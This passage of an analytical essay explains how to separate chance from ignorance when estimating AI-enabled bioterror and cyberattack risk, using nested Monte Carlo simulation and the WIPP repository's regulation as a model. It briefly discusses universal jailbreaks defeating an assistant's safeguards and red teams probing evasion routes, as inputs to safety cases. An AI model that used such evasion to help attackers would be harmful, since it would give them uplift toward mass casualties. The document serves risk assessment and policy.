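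Righetti's interval around 0.15% measures ignorance about a probability. The interval for deaths, from 146 to 35,000, is a range of possible values for the average yearly toll. It can't be a forecast of next year's deaths, because in well over 95% of years no such epidemic would happen and the number would be zero. One of the inputs is the number of deaths if an epidemic starts, which ranges from 100,000 to 10 million. That range belongs in the interval if it describes ignorance about the average epidemic. If it instead describes how much epidemics differ from one another, the interval for deaths includes some randomness, which is the reverse of DHS's mistake with the infectious dose.

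The chart in Righetti's summary marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so the 2,000 deaths are a median, but expected harm is calculated from the mean. If the distributions follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which roughly fits the published limits, the means are about 8,000 deaths a year without AI assistance and 58,000 with it. The increase is then about 50,000 a year instead of 12,000. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion and notes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. By this rough calculation, the increase in the mean would be four times that threshold, which the 12,000 deaths only just reach.

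The Forecasting Research Institute's interval is a 95% confidence interval for the median of the experts' answers, but it is easy to misread as a measure of how unsure the experts are. By the usual formula, such an interval for 46 experts runs roughly from the 17th-lowest answer to the 30th. With 4,600 experts who gave the same mix of answers, it would cover only the middle 3% of answers and be about a tenth as wide, although nobody would know any more about bioterrorism. To judge how unsure the experts are, a reader needs the spread of their answers and each expert's own range.

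Clymer and colleagues simulate chance by letting attackers start work at random times. But every run uses the same parameters, and they aggregate the runs into one curve of expected risk. They handle ignorance by choosing cautious inputs. Several cautious choices multiply together, so doubling each of four inputs makes the estimate 16 times too high, and a reader can't tell how much of the estimate comes from caution. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that too much caution risks "crying wolf".

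A cautious estimate of uplift also requires raising some inputs and lowering others, because uplift is the difference between two risks. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 3% chance with it. AI then adds 0.2 successes a year on average. An analyst who raised the 1% to 2% out of caution would halve the estimated uplift.

Some analysts avoid precise probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a framework that sorts risks into bands, each covering a wide range of probabilities. According to SaferAI's methodology paper, assessors multiply the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.2 a year and 0.1, which gives 1% a year. The 0.5 reflects ignorance about whether the capability exists, while at least part of the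 rest reflects chance. The yearly probability is 2% if the capability exists and 0 if it doesn't, but the 1% hides this, as the single figure did in world B. The band hides it too, because its width is the same whether the assessor is nearly certain or guessing. The framework does require assessors to document their uncertainty separately.

### Do the steps share their unknowns?

Multiplying averages can give a badly wrong result when one unknown affects several steps, as the earlier example of a group's competence showed. An AI system's capability is such an unknown, because a system that is good at one part of a cyberattack is likely to be good at the others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, concludes that most current risk models assume independent parameters, which is rarely justified.

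SaferAI's simulation avoids part of the problem by picking one expert at random in each draw and taking every value from that expert. A draw that picks a pessimist therefore uses pessimistic values at every step, without the error of averaging the experts' values at each step before multiplying.

The models also link the steps to benchmark scores. Changing the score changes the probability of every step that depends on it, so the models can represent the difference between weak and strong AI systems. But each published result uses a fixed score, and the main remaining uncertainty is what that score means. An expert who doubts that solving hacking puzzles is good preparation for attacking a real company should have the same doubt about every step. If the computer draws each step's probability separately from that expert's ranges, the result will tend to understate the uncertainty, as with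 the BTRA's independent draws.

Murray and colleagues concede that they did not model the obvious link between the number of attackers and their probability of success. An easier crime probably attracts more people. But modelling every such link takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45. The strength of each link is also unknown and has to be estimated, and they warn that this added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of modelling the link. They therefore argue for using few parameters.

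Righetti fixes the AI's capability in each scenario, which changes several steps of the estimate at once. The share of science graduates who could make a virus rises from about 1% to 11%, and the share of capable graduates who would try doubles. Fixing capability is a sensible way to handle an unknown that affects several steps, and it makes the assumption visible. But the estimated risk of 1% a year is conditional on the scenario, so anyone who wants the risk for a particular year still has to judge how likely it is that AI will have those abilities by then.

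Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent. A universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats an assistant's safeguards for any question, would break that assumption, because one person could find it and share it with every attacker. They study this case in a separate simulation in which the safeguards fail completely on a chosen date. With their example inputs, risk passes the acceptable level three months later, so a developer who can respond within a month has enough time. They assume the worst about this shared unknown and don't give it a probability. That is reasonable for a safety argument, but the three months come from a single set of inputs, and other plausible inputs could give the developer less time.

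### Can attackers switch methods?

SaferAI's models allow a limited amount of switching within an attack. Where there are several ways to complete a step, the analyst can let attackers try all of them or only one. If two independent methods each work with probability 0.3, attackers who can try both succeed with probability

0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51

Attackers who must choose one have a 0.3 chance. An analyst who picks the wrong rule would misjudge the step's probability by a factor of 1.7.

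The models don't let attackers move between the nine scenarios, and they leave out new defences. Murray and colleagues justify the second omission by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true for the first year or so, but the two omissions mean the models can't show whether a defence would stop attacks or only redirect them.

The researchers compared paired scenarios to look for signs that AI would let criminals take on bigger targets. For ransomware, the estimated number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly at all for large ones. For attacks on infrastructure, the estimated number of attackers rose more for large facilities, while successful attacks rose more for small ones. These comparisons can suggest which targets attackers might move to, but neither model represents a group choosing between them.

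Righetti's estimate covers a single route to harm and leaves anthrax and attacks by states to separate analyses. An attacker who gives up on engineering a virus drops out of the model. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, attackers ask the protected assistant for the same things in the same order as they would ask an unprotected one, and only take longer. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. The assumption that attackers keep to the same requests is hard to make conservative by adjusting a number, because an attacker who finds a shorter list of questions needs to get past the safeguards less often. Their red team partly makes up for this, because its members can try any method of evasion in any order and so can switch methods in ways the formula leaves out.

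Jackson and colleagues describe a different proposal that includes defences in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The network can represent different kinds of uncertainty separately. But a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. They mention two remedies, adding time steps to the model or updating it often, but warn that time steps would add many parameters and that the field may not have the resources to keep up with new risks.

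### What disagreement among experts measures

In 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the probability of a major biological terrorist attack in the next ten years. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reanalysed the answers in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Seventy-nine people replied, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. The median was 20% and the average 32.6%.

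The spread of answers from 0% to 100% is evidence of the experts' ignorance, not of variation in the world. All 79 were forecasting the same decade, and their answers differed because they knew different things or made different assumptions about what they didn't know. A simulation should therefore pick an expert once for each simulated world, rather than again for each attack.

Drawing an expert's estimate once per simulated world gives very different results from drawing one for every attempt. Suppose an analyst expects ten attempts at an attack and trusts two experts equally, one who thinks each attempt has a 1% chance of success and one who thinks it has a 50% chance. If one estimate is drawn at random and used for all ten attempts, 45% of simulated worlds have no successful attack. If a new estimate is drawn for every attempt, only 5% do. The expected number of successes is 2.55 either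 way. The second method treats the experts' disagreement as luck that varies from one attempt to the next, so most of it averages out.

A spread of answers is still an imperfect measure of ignorance. Lugar's office chose the participants, and he warned that the survey was not scientific. Booker and colleagues also found unusually many answers between 50% and 59%. Some people may say 50% to mean that they have no idea, rather than to give a probability. None of the attacks in the survey had happened by the time Booker and colleagues wrote, but that refutes only the people who had said 100%. An expert who had said 50% had also given a 50% chance of no attack.

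Experts' own ranges don't always make up for the weakness of the group's spread. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wide range. For each of the nine experts, Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were nearly as confident when they disagreed with the others as when they agreed. An interval built from one such expert would be too narrow, which is another reason for SaferAI to sample from all of them.

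The simulated experts raise the opposite problem, because their estimates vary too little. Their probability estimates were close to the human ones, within 6% on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Their answers also differed less from one another than the human experts' answers did. Unlike the human experts, the simulated ones did not become less sure as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that the invented profiles may have been too similar. Five answers from one AI model may be more like one expert answering five times than like a panel, so the narrow spread is weak evidence of how much anyone knows. In the eight scenarios without human estimates of uplift, the intervals are probably too narrow.

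Estimates can also agree because they share a source. Righetti's eleven reviewers gave medians close to Righetti's own, but they did so while reviewing Righetti's analysis. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than eleven independent estimates would have been.

Evidence should reduce disagreement that comes from ignorance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial by the organisation Active Site, which tested whether access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, improved people's laboratory skills. After forecasters had seen the results and one another's forecasts, the range of their estimates of biological risk narrowed notably, and most lowered their estimates slightly. This suggests that at least some of the original spread came from ignorance, although forecasters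 may also have moved towards one another's estimates out of politeness or caution, which would narrow the range without adding knowledge.

No trial can test the whole chain of stages in a biological attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that experts' probabilities for each stage can't be checked against attacks that have never happened. It contrasts this with cyberattacks, where analysts can compare all the terms in the calculation with observed frequencies. That contrast is fair for baseline risk, but it overstates how well analysts can check estimates of AI uplift in cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues note that attackers rarely publish their failures, that victims often stay silent, and that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in any of the risk factors. In both fields, uplift estimates, which matter most for AI policy, come from expert judgment.

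### Why an estimate needs a date

AI capability changes over time, unlike the loading of a die, so an expert's estimate can become wrong even if the expert made no mistake. The March 2025 pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* concluded that language models of the time gave attackers a "slight cyber uplift". That may have been accurate then, but the study provides no evidence about the models of late 2026.

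Forecasts of the rate of change have become outdated just as quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the cybersecurity tasks that AI systems can complete on their own by how long those tasks take human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut the doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then exceeded that trend. Task length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months.

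The biological forecasts became outdated even sooner. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. The institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert's 0.3% estimate presumably reflected, in part, a belief that this ability was years away. Once the result was known, the relevant figure was the 1.5% that experts in the same survey had given for a world in which AI had matched the team.

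In December 2026, AISI reported that two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Suppose, hypothetically, that an analyst had watched the earlier model fail ten times. The analyst could have been 95% confident that its chance of success was below 26%, or below 3% after 100 failures. More runs would have reduced ignorance about that model but not about its successor. If the analyst had given 3% as the chance that AI in general could break in, that precise estimate would have been completely wrong for the next model.

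The result does not translate directly into a probability of success against a real company. The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes more generally that its simulated networks lack the defensive tools of a well-protected organisation and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. So a risk model's parameter for success against a defended target probably rose by less than the jump from never to always, though how much less is a matter of ignorance.

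SaferAI designed its models to accommodate changes in AI capabilities. Experts estimate each risk factor at five levels of benchmark performance, so an analyst can enter a new AI system's score without starting again. This works only while the scores still distinguish one system from another. Once new systems solve every task, the benchmark cannot measure further progress, and Jackson and colleagues report that this is increasingly common. The experts' estimates are also least certain at the top of the scale, because no AI system had yet shown the abilities they were describing.

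The baseline also goes out of date. SaferAI based its figures for attacks without AI mostly on data from the previous two or three years, before attackers used AI widely. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as criminals come to use AI routinely in ways that investigators can't see. Analysts would then have to estimate both what AI adds to an attack and what attackers could do without it, and controlled trials with volunteers may be the only way to learn the latter.

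## How can an AI misuse estimate keep the two apart?

SaferAI's models could produce a full family of risk curves if they simulated chance in a second loop inside the one that draws the parameters. Analysts call this nested, or two-dimensional, Monte Carlo simulation. It supported the safety case for a US nuclear waste repository in the 1990s. It would be simple to add to most models of AI misuse, though deciding which inputs belong in which loop takes more thought than the programming.

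### The two loops

The procedure has six steps:

1. Sort the inputs into those that vary by chance and those that are fixed but unknown.
2. Draw one value for every unknown. Together, the values describe one way the world might be.
3. Keep these values fixed and simulate a year: draw the number of attempts, whether each one succeeds and how many people each success kills.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, say 100,000, without touching the unknowns.
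5. For each level of harm, calculate the share of simulated years that reached or exceeded it. This gives one risk curve.
6. Return to step 2, draw new values for the unknowns and produce another curve. Stop after a few hundred curves.

Steps 3 and 4 are the inner loop, and steps 2 to 6 are the outer loop. Readers who want only the combined distribution can get it by averaging the finished curves.

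The 100,000 simulated years are reruns of the same year, not successive years. An analyst estimating the risk for 2027 to 2031 has to simulate all five years in each pass of the inner loop, including any growth in AI capabilities.

If the inner loop is too short, its sampling noise looks like ignorance. Suppose analysts know that the yearly probability of a catastrophe is exactly 0.45%, so all the curves should be identical. With only 1,000 simulated years per curve, each simulation will produce four or five catastrophes on average, but often as few as one or as many as eight. The curves will then range from about 0.1% to 0.8%. With 100,000 simulated years per curve, the range shrinks to between about 0.42% and 0.48%.

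### Which loop an input belongs in

Analysts can sort the inputs by imagining the same year run again from 1 January, with the same people, AI systems and safeguards. Quantities that could come out differently belong in the inner loop, while those that would be the same but that the analysts don't know belong in the outer loop.

| Input | In a rerun of the year | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts this year | Could differ | Inner |
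| Long-run average number of attempts a year | Same | Outer |
| Whether a particular attempt succeeds | Could differ | Inner |
| How much the AI system improves attackers' chances | Same | Outer |
| Wind and crowd size on the day | Could differ | Inner |
| Dose of the pathogen that infects a typical person | Same | Outer |
| Whether anyone has a working jailbreak on 1 January | Same | Outer |

This test would have caught Battelle's error with the infectious dose, because a typical person's susceptibility would be the same in every rerun.

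Some inputs combine randomness and ignorance and need to be split. Different people might make the attempts in a rerun, so the next attacker's skill is partly random. But analysts also don't know how skilled attackers are on average, or how much they differ. The outer loop should therefore draw an average and a spread, and the inner loop should use them to draw each attacker's skill. Righetti's range for the deaths in an epidemic may need to be split the same way.

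Whether a quantity varies between reruns can depend on when the reruns start. If a developer may or may not release a more capable system in June, the year's AI capability could differ between reruns that start in January but not between reruns that start in July. The analyst has to choose a start date and report it. Adding a safeguard also changes the year being rerun, so analysts comparing safeguards should run both loops again for each one and let the simulated attackers respond to it.

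### An invented example

Suppose there are an average of four attempted AI-assisted mass-casualty attacks a year. Every attempt has the same probability of success, but nobody knows what it is. Analysts give a weight of 0.70 to a probability of 0.2%, 0.25 to 2% and 0.05 to 10%. A successful attack has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 10% chance of killing 100,000. The outer loop draws a success probability, and the inner loop then simulates the number of attempts, which of them succeed and how many people die.

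If the outer loop draws 2%, most of the simulated years will contain a few failed attempts and no deaths. Out of 100,000 years, about 7,700 will have at least one success, and about 800 will have at least one attack that kills 100,000 people.

This example is simple enough that a formula can replace the inner loop. If p is the success probability, there are 4 × p × 0.1 attacks a year on average that kill 100,000. If attempts arrive independently, the probability of at least one such attack in a year is

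1 − e^(−0.4p)

For a p of 10%, this is 3.9%. The other results follow in the same way:

| Success probability | Weight | Chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a year | Chance of at least 100,000 deaths in a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.70 | 0.8% | 0.08% | 87 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 7.7% | 0.8% | 872 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 33% | 3.9% | 4,360 |
| Combined | | 4.1% | 0.45% | 497 |

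Each of the first three rows gives two points on a risk curve, and the last row gives their weighted average.

Suppose a regulator will allow the AI system only if the yearly probability of an attack that kills 100,000 is below 1%. The combined figure of 0.45% is less than half the limit, but there is a 5% chance that the true figure is 3.9%, almost four times the limit.

The worst case has a weight of 0.05, yet it contributes 43% of the combined probability. Raising its weight to about 0.19, and lowering the mildest case's weight to match, would bring the combined figure to 1%. Few experts could say with confidence why the weight should be 0.05 and not 0.19. A regulator who saw only the combined figure of 0.45% would not know that approval depended on this judgement.

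The law of total variance is a poor guide to how much ignorance matters in this estimate. Ignorance about the success probability accounts for only about 2% of the variance in yearly deaths, and nearly all of the variance comes from chance in whether a rare attack succeeds. But this ignorance is the only reason to doubt that the system meets the limit.

Keeping the curves separate also makes the estimate easy to revise. Suppose at least one attack succeeds in the first year and neither attackers nor defenders react. By Bayes' theorem, the weights change from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to about 0.14, 0.47 and 0.40. The combined probability for the next year rises from 0.45% to 1.9%, which exceeds the limit. The analyst only has to reweight the three curves, not rerun the simulation.

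Estimating uplift requires running the inner loop twice for each set of unknowns, once with the AI system and once without, and comparing the results. Suppose AI doubles an attempt's chance of success in all three cases, so the chances without it are 0.1%, 1% and 5%. If the program drew the unknowns separately for the two runs, it would sometimes compare a 0.2% chance of success with AI to a 5% chance without it. It would then report a 22% chance that AI had made attacks less likely to succeed, which is impossible under the analysts' assumptions.

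### Redrawing an unknown for every event

One misplaced line of code can easily ruin a nested simulation. If the line that draws a value for an unknown is inside the inner loop, the computer picks a new value for every event, which has the same effect as choosing a new expert for every attempt.

An estimate might cover 100 attempts whose success probability is either 1% or 9%, with both values equally likely. If the computer draws the probability once and uses it for all 100 attempts, the chance of no successes is the average of 0.99¹⁰⁰ and 0.91¹⁰⁰, or 18%. If it redraws the probability for each attempt, every attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the chance of no successes is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

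| | Drawn once and shared | Redrawn for each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of no successes | 18% | 0.6% |
| Chance of ten or more successes | 21% | 2.8% |

The error is hard to notice because it doesn't change the expected number of successes. One check is to raise the number of attempts to 10,000. The share that succeed will then be close to 1% in some runs and 9% in others if the program is correct, but close to 5% in every run if it has the error.

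In the example with four attempts a year, the same mistake would hardly change the combined probability of 0.45%. But every curve would give about 0.45%, and the results would no longer show the 5% chance that the risk is almost four times the limit.

Some unknowns are shared by several attempts but not all. A group's competence affects all of its own attempts but not other groups' attempts, so the program should draw it once for each group. The abilities of a widely used AI system affect every attacker who uses it, so the program should draw them once for each set of unknowns.

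### A regulator that uses both layers

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a US repository for waste containing plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. It lies about 2,000 feet underground in a layer of salt in New Mexico. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs it, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether it is safe enough.

The main safety standard specifies two points on a risk curve. Over 10,000 years, the chance that escaping radioactive material exceeds a set limit must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance that it exceeds ten times that limit must be less than 1 in 1,000. An appendix to the standard, which the legal reference site CustomsMobile reproduces, lets analysts include their ignorance about parameters in a single curve and judge the site by that curve.

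In 1996, EPA wrote additional rules for WIPP alone. One of them, *Results of performance assessments* (2006 edition), requires DOE to show the full range of risk curves. It also requires enough curves to give a 95% probability that the highest one exceeds the 99th percentile of all the curves the model could produce. With n random curves, that probability is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, so DOE needs at least 299. DOE must also show with 95% statistical confidence that the mean curve meets the standard.

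In *Computational Structure of a Performance Assessment Involving Stochastic and Subjective Uncertainty* (1996), the mathematician Jon Helton described how DOE's analysts met these rules. Each pass of the inner loop simulated one possible 10,000-year future. Chance determined when and where people would drill into the site, whether they would hit pressurized brine, how they would plug the hole and when anyone would mine nearby. At the assumed rate, people would drill about 27 boreholes in 10,000 years, and four-fifths of them would miss the waste.

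The outer loop drew values for 57 unknowns, including the strength of the decaying waste and the permeability of old boreholes, whose plausible values covered a factor of 1,000. DOE made three separate sets of 100 draws and simulated 10,000 futures for each draw, which gave 300 risk curves.

Helton, Anderson and colleagues report in *Summary Discussion of the 1996 Performance Assessment* that even the 90th percentile of the curves was well below the limits. EPA certified the site in May 1998, and the first waste arrived in March 1999.

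In an analysis for the 2009 recertification, one of the 300 curves exceeded the limit at the one-in-10 level, according to DOE's *Compliance Recertification Application 2014 for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014). DOE attributed this partly to a simplification that overestimated how much brine could escape. EPA examined the curve and decided that the site still complied, because compliance depends on the mean. The mean release at the one-in-10 level was only 0.09 times the limit.

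Under a rule like this, the AI system in the invented example would pass too, since its mean of 0.45% is below 1%. But its developer would also have to publish the 3.9% curve, and officials could ask for evidence about that case before approving the system. The approach judges the system by the mean, as the decision theorists prefer, and shows leaders how unsure the analysts are, as DHS thinks it should.

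The 95% statistical confidence is easy to misunderstand because it covers only the error from using 300 draws instead of infinitely many, which DOE estimates by comparing its three sets of 100. In the 2009 analysis, the interval around the mean ran from 0.09 to 0.10 of the limit, even though one curve was above the limit. More draws would narrow the interval but add no information about the repository.

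A mistake in the 2004 application also affected this comparison. DOE explains that the analysts loaded the wrong files for two of the three sets, so some parameter values were reused when they should have been drawn again. This is roughly the opposite of redrawing an unknown too often, and it could have made the sets agree more closely than they should have. EPA required DOE to correct the files and rerun the analysis.

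The curves also show only the ignorance that the analysts chose to include. EPA's rules base the future drilling rate on the previous 100 years of drilling in the region, so all 300 curves in the 1996 assessment used the same rate. Nobody knows how much people will drill there 5,000 years from now, but that ignorance did not affect the distance between the curves.

When DOE asked to use two replacement waste areas, EPA (2025) tested changes to several inputs, including the drilling rate and the chemistry of the waste. DOE had assumed that plutonium and similar elements would be in one chemical state in half of its draws and in another state in the rest. EPA used the first state in every draw. With all of EPA's changes, the mean release at the one-in-10 level rose from 0.06 to 0.26 times the limit. The site still complied, and EPA approved the request, but the fourfold increase is far larger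 than would seem possible from the confidence intervals in earlier assessments.

A regulator of AI could likewise fix the number of attempts per year by rule. Developers' estimates would then be easier to compare, but their curves would leave out the uncertainty in one of the least certain inputs. The comparison with drilling is also imperfect, because people drilling for oil, unlike terrorists, do not look for the site's weakest point.

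### Unknowns with bounds but no weights

DOE had laboratory and field data for many of its unknowns. For AI misuse, experts may be able to defend a range of values but not a particular distribution within it. In the invented example, they might agree that the success probability is between 0.2% and 10% but not be willing to weight the values in between.

An analyst can use a probability box to represent an uncertain quantity. Ferson and colleagues define the box by lower and upper limits on the probability that the quantity is no greater than x, for each value of x. If the analyst knows the type of distribution but only a range for its parameters, the box encloses every distribution of that type with parameters in that range.

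In the example, this takes two runs of the inner loop, one with a success probability of 0.2% and one with 10%. The chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a year is then between 0.8% and 33%, and the chance of at least 100,000 is between 0.08% and 3.9%. The box is the area between the two risk curves. Without weights, the analysts can't tell from it whether the system meets the 1% limit.

Bounds can be more informative when analysts use them for only some of the unknowns, such as the frequency of attacks, where Darby thought them most necessary. Suppose the experts accept the weights for the success probability but can say only that there are between 1 and 16 attempts a year. The combined probability of an attack that kills 100,000 is then between 0.11% and 1.75%, and it passes 1% at about nine attempts a year. Officials can ask intelligence analysts whether nine attempts a year is plausible,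 which is easier to answer than how likely each possible number is.

This calculation needs only the two ends of the range because more attempts always mean more risk. Not every input works this way. Helton and colleagues report that at WIPP, a high borehole permeability increases the long-term flow of radioactive material into the groundwater but reduces some of the releases to the surface during drilling. An analyst who has only bounds for such an input has to search the whole range, and may find that the worst value for one outcome is the best for another.

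Probability boxes can also include curves that contradict the model's assumptions. In the example, a curve with a 3.9% chance of at least 1,000 deaths and the same 3.9% chance of at least 100,000 fits inside the box. But that curve would mean that every successful attack killed at least 100,000 people, whereas in the model only one in ten does. A family of curves avoids this problem because each curve comes from one consistent set of values.

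The box can also lose information about its sources. Ferson and colleagues give a numerical example that also applies to experts. If one expert puts a quantity between 1 and 3, another puts it between 2 and 4, and the analyst trusts them equally, the box is the same as if they had said 1 to 4 and 2 to 3. Only the second case includes an expert who is confident that the value is between 2 and 3, but the box does not show this.

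The results also depend heavily on where the experts set the bounds. If they decided that the success probability could be as high as 20% instead of 10%, the upper limit on the yearly chance of 100,000 deaths would double to 7.7%. The same change to the worst of the three weighted cases would raise the combined figure only from 0.45% to 0.64%. A regulator who decides by the upper limit therefore relies on the experts' judgement about the most extreme value, which is probably the one they know least about.

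Bayesians, who would use ordinary probability throughout, have a practical point, because the regulator must still approve or refuse the AI system. If the limit falls inside the box, the regulator needs some other basis for the decision, such as a rule to assume the worst or a rough set of weights.

### What separation costs

WIPP's 300 curves required 3 million simulated futures, and Helton reports that one run of the main model of underground flow took one to two hours. Running it for every future would have taken more than 300 years of processor time. The analysts instead ran it 1,800 times for representative cases and used those results to estimate releases in the other futures.

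Most models of AI misuse only multiply and add a few quantities, so an ordinary computer could simulate millions of years quickly. The simulation takes longer if a detailed epidemic model estimates the harm, as Battelle found with the BTRA. Analysts can then run the slow model for a limited number of cases, as at WIPP. Very rare events also need a long inner loop. With a yearly probability of 0.08%, 10,000 simulated years will contain only about eight events, give or take three, so a formula is better where one exists.

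Elicitation becomes harder because experts have to answer two kinds of questions. They must say how much the death toll varies from one attack to another and, separately, how unsure they are about the average toll. They must also consider whether their errors on different questions would go in the same direction. The invented example avoided most of this by treating the rate of attempts and the split between small and large attacks as known exactly. A real estimate would need ranges for those too.

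Experts and analysts may also give pessimistic answers when they are unsure. Helton and colleagues observed this tendency at WIPP and argue against it. If some inputs are deliberately pessimistic, the distance between the curves reflects both ignorance and caution, so nobody can use it to decide which research would help most. Helton and colleagues prefer honest ranges, with any caution left to the regulator's limit. Safety cases that rely on cautious inputs, such as the one by Clymer and colleagues, would have to change to meet this standard.

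DOE's analysts completed an assessment of WIPP each year from 1989 to 1992 before the one that supported certification, and each helped them find errors and choose experiments. The repository changes slowly enough for occasional reviews, and in 2023 EPA allowed more than seven years between two applications, as its *WIPP Certification and Recertification* explains. An estimate of AI misuse could be out of date within months, so analysts would do better with a small model that has a few important unknowns and that they can rerun whenever a more capable AI system appears.

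Officials would also have to understand the results. A chart of 300 overlapping curves is hard to interpret, and DHS's much simpler bars confused even the experts who reviewed them. The results of the invented example could be reported in two sentences: "The yearly probability of an attack that kills 100,000 people is 0.45% on average. There is a 5% chance that it is really 3.9%, depending on how often attempts succeed."

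Sometimes even this is unnecessary. The system would meet a regulatory limit of 5% in all three cases and fail a limit of 0.05% in all three. Analysts can check by running the lowest and highest plausible values first. They need to ask experts for weights only if the two results fall on opposite sides of the limit.
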